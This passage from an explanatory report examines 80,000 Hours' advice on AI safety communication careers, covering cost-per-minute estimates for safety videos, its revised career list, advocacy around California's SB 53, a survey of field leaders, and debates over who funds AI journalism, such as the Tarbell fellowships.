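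The same commenter asked whether slow, expensive videos made sense if AGI was near. Messinger said she gave short timelines enough weight that averaging more than three months per video seemed bad, but she was unsure about making one as often as every week. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026) reported that the video team had doubled to four people, out of 50 staff in total, and that the podcast team was growing from seven to ten. By August, 80,000 Hours (2026) was calling the podcast team its "studio team".

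### What a minute of attention costs

In September 2025, Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on “GiveWell for AI Safety”*, made a broader estimate, comparing AI in Context with other YouTube channels on AI safety. Both had ties to Manifund, a funding platform, and Chen said that videos on AI safety were among its most popular projects. For each channel they multiplied views by video length and by the share watched, which they put at 33% when a creator had not supplied the real figure. They then multiplied the result by three judgements of quality:

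- **Audience:** how much it matters to reach these viewers, where 1 is a person chosen at random from the whole world.
- **Fidelity:** how well the video conveys an important message, where 1 is the average video by Robert Miles, a long-established AI safety YouTuber.
- **Alignment:** how far the message matches what the evaluator wants people to hear, from −1 to 1.

Suppose a 20-minute video costs $10,000 and gets 100,000 views, and viewers watch a third of it on average, for a total of about 667,000 minutes. Multiplying that by scores of 4 for audience, 0.5 for fidelity and 1 for alignment, then dividing by the cost, gives 133 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. An evaluator who scored the audience at 1 would get 33.

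Abramovitch and Chen found that good channels produced 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. They calculated that a dollar would buy about 10 minutes if donors paid people the average world income to watch, and about 8 minutes of YouTube advertising. Some of this gap comes from the quality scores, and the figures for several channels were too unreliable for donors to use the ranking to choose which channel to fund. Michael Trazzi, whose TikTok clips had scored 18, recalculated the score as 389 using his own data on viewing time and costs, though Abramovitch disputed the costs. Miles said that the estimate overstated his funding and left out his most-watched videos, understating his cost-effectiveness by a factor of at least 12.

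The choice of unit also affects the comparison. A commenter who ranked the channels by views per dollar put Trazzi's clips first, at 217, compared with 36 for AI in Context. Abramovitch preferred to count minutes because people seldom act on something they watched for a few seconds. Others in the thread thought the first minute on a new subject counts for more than the hundredth.

The evidence on what viewers did afterwards was mostly anecdotal. Abramovitch asked about 50 people, most of them at San Francisco gatherings, to name AI safety YouTubers. All of them thought of Miles first, and three said they worked in the field partly because of him. This suggests that videos can change careers, but a sample of people near the field can't show how many viewers did nothing. Trazzi gave a more concrete example: the channel Siliconversations made a video urging viewers to email their political representatives.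 About 80,000 views led to some 2,000 emails, or one for every 40 views. The channel asked for a specific, countable act, though sending an email takes far less commitment than changing careers.

In the same thread, the founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which had worked mostly through newspapers and magazines, estimated its cost-effectiveness at 254 minutes per dollar. The estimate was not adjusted for quality and used circulation figures that were probably too high. In the organization's surveys, an average of 22% of people changed their minds about whether AI was an existential risk after seeing an article or video, and still held the new view later. If these figures are even roughly right, articles may be competitive with video.

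### The list in September 2025

None of this had moved communication up the career rankings. In September 2025 the main list from 80,000 Hours ran in this order:

1. AI governance and policy
2. AI safety technical research
3. Reducing catastrophic biological risks
4. Information security
5. Expertise in AI hardware
6. Work with Chinese companies and others on making AI safe
7. Grantmaking
8. Helping other talented people to work on pressing problems
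9. Reducing the dangers of nuclear weapons
10. Operations at organisations working on pressing problems
11. Research into which global problems matter most

80,000 Hours placed building a platform to spread important ideas below these, in an unranked group with earning to give and academic research. The main list mentioned communications only as one way to work on nuclear weapons. Yet 80,000 Hours justified the eighth path with the same argument about recruiting two other people that it had used for communication.

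The success of AI in Context didn't create many openings for readers either, because a channel with millions of viewers needs only one host. In May 2026, Koehler advertised three jobs supporting Floyd, only one of them full-time. The full-time job was based in Berkeley, California, and paid at least $125,000, about twice the median for American journalists.

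## Advocacy, journalism and the reorganised list of top paths (2026)

80,000 Hours gave communicators more prominence in 2026. By April 80,000 Hours was listing journalism in its site menu under "Other top paths", and by June 80,000 Hours had added AI safety advocacy to the AI-focused careers there. AI safety advocacy is work to get lawmakers, companies or the public to act on AI risk. The new career review, 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy*, covers four kinds of work:

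1. meeting lawmakers, their staff or AI company employees to press for a specific decision
2. building coalitions with other groups that share a concern
3. organising people to call their representatives, protest or boycott a product
4. shaping how the general public sees the issue.

A journalist could move most easily into shaping public opinion, which uses the skills 80,000 Hours described in 2023 on its page about communicating ideas. The other work depends more on trusted relationships and knowing how a legislature or company really makes decisions.

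80,000 Hours argues for advocacy partly because nobody has to read a paper that shows what a government should do. One expert told 80,000 Hours, "I'd rather you meet 50 people in DC than write 50 pages", and asked where researchers' two-page summaries and short posts were. 80,000 Hours also thinks advocates are scarce, because AI safety has mostly attracted analytical people who prefer research, and because advocacy has no established fellowships to train newcomers.

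Michael Dickens, who reviewed the field for the research group Rethink Priorities, also thought advocacy was neglected. He cited an estimate, based on LinkedIn data, that AI governance has three researchers for every advocate. This doesn't show that the ratio is wrong, since one advocate can present the work of several researchers. His stronger argument is that researchers would ideally spend 10 to 20 years reaching a consensus on policy before anyone campaigned for it, but powerful AI may well arrive first.

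80,000 Hours gave advocacy the same label as journalism, "Sometimes recommended — personal fit dependent", though it investigated advocacy in more depth. It thinks the work suits people with experience in politics, campaigns, public relations or the media. They also need to accept slow progress and be willing to tailor a message to people who don't share all their views.

### How SB 53 became law

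The review's main example is SB 53, a California law that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety protocols, protect whistleblowers and report catastrophic incidents. It followed SB 1047, the bill that was awaiting the governor's decision in August 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 to require safety testing before release and make companies liable for certain harms. Encode AI, the Secure AI Project and other advocacy groups helped get it through the legislature, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

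Newsom then created a panel to recommend a different approach. The panel suggested transparency rules and whistleblower protections, which gave Wiener a template and some political credibility. Wiener introduced a placeholder bill in January 2025 and later made concessions, limiting it to the largest companies and dropping a requirement for outside audits. The governor's office mostly stayed out until August, when it brokered the final terms. Newsom signed the bill in September.

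Named advocacy groups co-sponsored an AI safety bill that became law. This is better evidence about AI than anything in the journalism review, whose success stories all concerned other subjects. But the senator, governor, panel and companies also shaped the result, so the history can't show how much the advocates contributed.

It also complicates the contrast between papers and action, because a panel's recommendations supplied much of the law's content. The recommendations had that influence because the governor had asked for them and a senator was ready to use them. The case therefore supports combining research with advocacy more than choosing advocacy over research. The law's passage doesn't show how much it reduces risk, since its supporters won by asking for less than they had in SB 1047.

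80,000 Hours acknowledges that several groups may claim credit for the same success. Successes may also be temporary. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter that stopped the company's work on AI for military targeting, but Google has since agreed to let the US government use its models for "all lawful purposes".

### When advocacy backfires

Bad advocacy can also damage other people's work. Lawmakers and their staff have little time, so one badly run meeting may reduce other groups' access or credibility. 80,000 Hours warns against wasting energy on disputes within the movement, and calls lawbreaking and violence immoral as well as ineffective. It also thinks that overly cautious advocates may play down the danger or miss an opportunity.

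Dickens was less worried about a backlash. Dickens had found in earlier research that peaceful protests increased public support, and inferred that milder advocacy was unlikely to do worse, but admitted having no direct evidence for this. However, Dickens believed that much past advocacy on AI risk had backfired in a different way, by telling people how important AI was and so encouraging them to build it. Fenwick had raised a similar danger only as a hypothetical. Dickens concluded that advocates should stress that AI is risky rather than that it is a big deal.

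Partisanship is another danger, as Harris and Klein had said of media coverage. 80,000 Hours cites a *Washington Post* poll in which 51% of voters trusted neither party on AI, while 19% trusted the Democrats and 18% the Republicans. It takes this as a sign that opinion is still open to influence. That helps careful advocates, but it also means a clumsy campaign could help make AI a partisan issue.

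### The survey of AI safety leaders

As evidence that advocacy is neglected, 80,000 Hours cites a February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders, who identified it as the most under-resourced part of the field relative to its importance. The respondents were about to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. The organisers listed 14 areas of work and asked respondents to choose up to three where adding significantly more resources was most important.

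Fifty-eight people answered. Advocacy ranked first, followed by policy and governance, advocacy aimed at companies, and relations between China and the United States. Technical safety research ranked tenth, chosen by only about nine people (15%).

The result is striking because many people in the field have made their careers in research. But it measures where this group wanted extra resources, not the total value of each area. Someone could think technical research matters most and still leave it out because it already has more money. The group was also narrow. One critic objected that the organisers had invited people who broadly agreed with one another and given them memos to read, and guessed that the group represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. An organiser agreed that the event selected for certain views but thought the memos had less influence than the critic believed.

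### A list without ranks

If 80,000 Hours had simply followed the survey, advocacy would have been near the top of its new list of careers. 80,000 Hours' *Top career paths*, as it stood in early June 2026, put a "key bottleneck" label on six others:

- AI safety fieldbuilding, which means getting more people to work on the main AI problems
- grantmaking
- pandemic prevention and biosecurity
- US electoral politics
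- scaling organisations
- technical governance, which connects technical expertise with policy.

Another 18 careers had no label. They included journalism, public thought leadership (building a public profile to spread important ideas), AI safety advocacy and AI safety technical research.

The September 2025 list numbered its careers from 1 to 11, but the new one has no numbers. The labelled careers come first. Within each group, the order is alphabetical, except that careers whose guides are still "coming soon" are at the end. Journalism comes after founding new organisations only because of the alphabetical order. 80,000 Hours tells readers to start with a broad list and then choose by personal fit.

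The label suggests some order of priority, but 80,000 Hours does not define it on the list. A bottleneck normally holds back everything else, so the label probably marks places where an extra person would help most. It can't measure total importance, because technical research was second in September 2025 and now has no label. Advocacy might have no label because there are few advocacy jobs, but grantmaking has the label and is a small field too.

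Joining the list was a promotion for journalism and public thought leadership, since 80,000 Hours had for years kept such careers outside its main recommendations. But the list also more than doubled, from 11 careers to 24, partly because 80,000 Hours divided broad fields such as governance into several paths, and it includes earning to give. A place on the list therefore means less than it once did, and 80,000 Hours still labels its review of journalism "Sometimes recommended".

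### Communication as strategy and as a way in

80,000 Hours gives communication a larger place in its own work. In its May 2026 strategy, it kept two of its 2025 goals: communicating why and how to make advanced AI go well, and helping people get jobs working on this. It describes its videos as long, documentary-like stories about AI risk, and its podcast as AI content for everyone from newcomers to people working on governance. It also counts the AI language models that serve its readers as part of its target audience.

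80,000 Hours hopes its audience will contribute "especially via their careers", so much of its work is recruiting people for paths other than communication. It also says it would work on something else if it no longer thought AI was the most pressing problem.

Todd was more encouraging about communication jobs in the podcast episode that Qureshi hosted in May. He called communications "another huge bottleneck", and counted public relations, media work for organisations and individual writing as part of it. He thought people could move into communications, operations or policy roles in a couple of months, even without a background in AI. He suggested learning the basics from a short reading list and a course, asking people at target organisations what they need, applying widely, and producing a piece of work to show employers.

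Todd's use of "bottleneck" doesn't match the labels on the June list, where no path devoted to communication has one. This may be partly because he was talking about a skill that many organisations need, while the list covers whole careers. An experienced press officer could learn enough about AI in a few months. A beginner would find it much harder, and in its advocacy review 80,000 Hours suggests that people without relevant experience first spend a year gaining some, possibly as a journalist.

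### Jasmine Sun on reporting from inside the AI world

Jasmine Sun gave a reporter's view of the career in an interview that Qureshi recorded on 4 June. Sun writes a newsletter from San Francisco, contributes to *The Atlantic* and calls her work an "anthropology of disruption". She goes to parties, talks to every faction and asks the people building AI what they believe.

According to the 80,000 Hours transcript, Sun had held hour-long, off-the-record conversations with researchers at leading AI companies. She asked what they would tell an ordinary 17-year-old about preparing for the future, and almost all had no idea. Most people she knew in the industry expected many workers to lose their jobs within a few years. Some kept building AI because they hoped for cures and abundance, and others because they thought a rival would build it anyway.

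Sun thinks these beliefs matter because so few people can build the most advanced systems, which gives their personal views unusual influence. A reporter can learn things about them that a technical paper would never contain. However, readers can't check anonymous conversations, and her interviewees weren't chosen as a representative sample. Her interviews are good evidence that such views exist, but much weaker evidence of how common they are.

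Sun also said that when she writes about what AI can do, editors almost always ask whether it is just marketing. She thinks many journalists became too suspicious after the false promises of cryptocurrency. In response, she asks independent experts the same questions and takes a claim more seriously when people with no money at stake agree with it. She sometimes asks the chatbot Claude whether everyone quoted in a draft would consider it fair, though not necessarily flattering.

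Sun was firm that nobody can do credible journalism or policy advocacy while working for an AI company. "You are correctly seen as a shill," she said. This goes further than Koehler's warning in 2020 about non-technical roles at AI companies. Sun thought independent jobs paid less than those at AI companies and came with less professional support, and she had seen many independent writers and policy thinkers leave for the companies. Journalists who take existential risk seriously also face mockery from colleagues, and she had heard senior media people dismiss fellows of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism as "Anthropic shills".

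### Who pays for AI journalism

Those attacks raise a serious objection to 80,000 Hours' advice. When someone becomes a journalist to reduce AI risk and is paid by people worried about that risk, as is clearest with Tarbell, readers may reasonably wonder how independent the reporting is.

Tarbell trains fellows for three months and then places them in newsrooms for nine. Its hosts have included Bloomberg, *Time*, NBC News and *The Guardian*. The Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* page lists salaries of $75,000 to $120,000, and more for senior fellows. Even the lowest is above the median for American journalists. The fellowship makes it easier to enter a shrinking industry, but the process is slow. People who applied in autumn 2026 would start in a newsroom in September 2027.

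According to *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in Manifund's grants database, Tarbell has received about $26 million since 2022. Coefficient Giving provided 89% of it, and Jaan Tallinn, a donor to AI safety work, provided 8%. Coefficient Giving is also 80,000 Hours' largest donor, so it funds much of the advice to consider journalism as well as a leading way into the job.

The dispute became public after a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported in autumn 2025 that OpenAI had made legal threats against its nonprofit critics. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter, but did not object to the reporting itself. The Future of Life Institute, one of the nonprofits in the story, funded Tarbell. NBC then added a disclosure.

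The institute had given $150,000, less than 1% of Tarbell's funding in Manifund's records. Nobody showed that it had influenced the story, and the complaint gave no reason to doubt the facts. But the complaint was justified on disclosure, because readers should have known about the connection from the start, as Vox's readers had with Future Perfect's funding.

The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed articles by Tarbell fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics. The newspaper thought many of the fellows' angles matched the concerns of effective altruists. Its examples included deepfakes, cheating, self-harm and the energy use of data centres, which plenty of other reporters cover too. The review had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the fellows wrote differently from other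 journalists on the same beat. It noted that some fellows had written positive stories about AI.

Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, replied that a strict firewall separates its funding from the fellows' work, and that Tarbell never directs assignments or angles. Fellows answer to their host newsroom's editors, and Tarbell says it chooses them for journalistic excellence and knowledge of AI rather than ideology. Tani thought the fellows had produced real scoops, some critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI, but suggested that editors hesitate before taking reporters paid by a group with a point of view. Tani's outlet, Semafor, had briefly hosted a fellow and ended the arrangement without publishing any of their work.

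The firewall addresses interference with particular stories, but it can't remove the effects of choosing who becomes a reporter, what they learn in training and which subject they cover. Tarbell also recruits on the EA Forum, where *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open* gives three reasons to choose journalism. Two, leading public debate and holding AI companies accountable, are ordinary aims for a reporter. The third, to "drive engagement with specific policy proposals", sounds closer to advocacy.

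Several outside sources are putting more money into journalism about AI. Tani (2026) reported in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that Tarbell would make $10 million available to newsrooms and reporting projects by the end of 2027. According to Editor and Publisher, the first grants gave NPR $480,000 for a video podcast and $250,000 for coverage of AI, politics and money. Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* that OpenAI had pledged another $10 million in cash and product credits to AI fellowships at the Lenfest Institute, which supports local news.

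Funders sceptical of existential risk also have their own aims. In *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* (2026), the Pulitzer Center criticised technology companies for "pushing inevitability and extinction narratives" and required each of its fellows to carry out an impact plan. Working without a newsroom doesn't avoid the problem. Sun has received support from the Omidyar Network and Emergent Ventures as well as her subscribers. She values having no outside editorial oversight, but this also means no editor has to approve what she publishes.

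With so much money arriving, AI journalism may also be less neglected than it was. In a 2025 review that Manifund reproduces, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that the field needed much more investment because technology reporting was already growing daily. He would still have been happy for Tarbell to receive more funding.

### Reporting, opinion and advocacy

How much any of this matters depends on what kind of work the person is doing. The jobs use many of the same skills but carry different obligations:

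| | Reporting | Opinion writing | Advocacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task | Find out what is true and publish it | Argue openly for a view | Get someone to take a particular decision |
| Evidence that hurts the cause | Must report it if it matters to the story | Should answer it fairly | May leave it to opponents, but must not mislead |
| Example | NBC's story about OpenAI | Tufekci's article on masks | The campaign for SB 53 |

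Wanting to reduce AI risk doesn't disqualify anyone from reporting on it. A reporter who covers hospitals because they care about patients can still be fair to hospitals, and every editor chooses some subjects over others. The problem begins when the motive also determines the reporter's conclusions. A good test is whether the reporter would publish a solid story showing that an AI safety group had exaggerated its evidence. Klein had asked donors to accept much the same risk of unfavourable coverage.

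80,000 Hours' list distinguishes journalists, who "inform the public on important issues", from advocates, who "get decision-makers to act on AI risk". It blurs this distinction when it recommends a year in journalism as preparation for advocacy. The experience would be useful, but a reporter who already plans to join a campaign has a conflict of interest when covering it, and should tell an editor. The order of the two jobs also matters, because an advocacy group will usually welcome a former reporter, while a newsroom may hesitate to give the AI beat to someone who has just spent two years lobbying for a bill.
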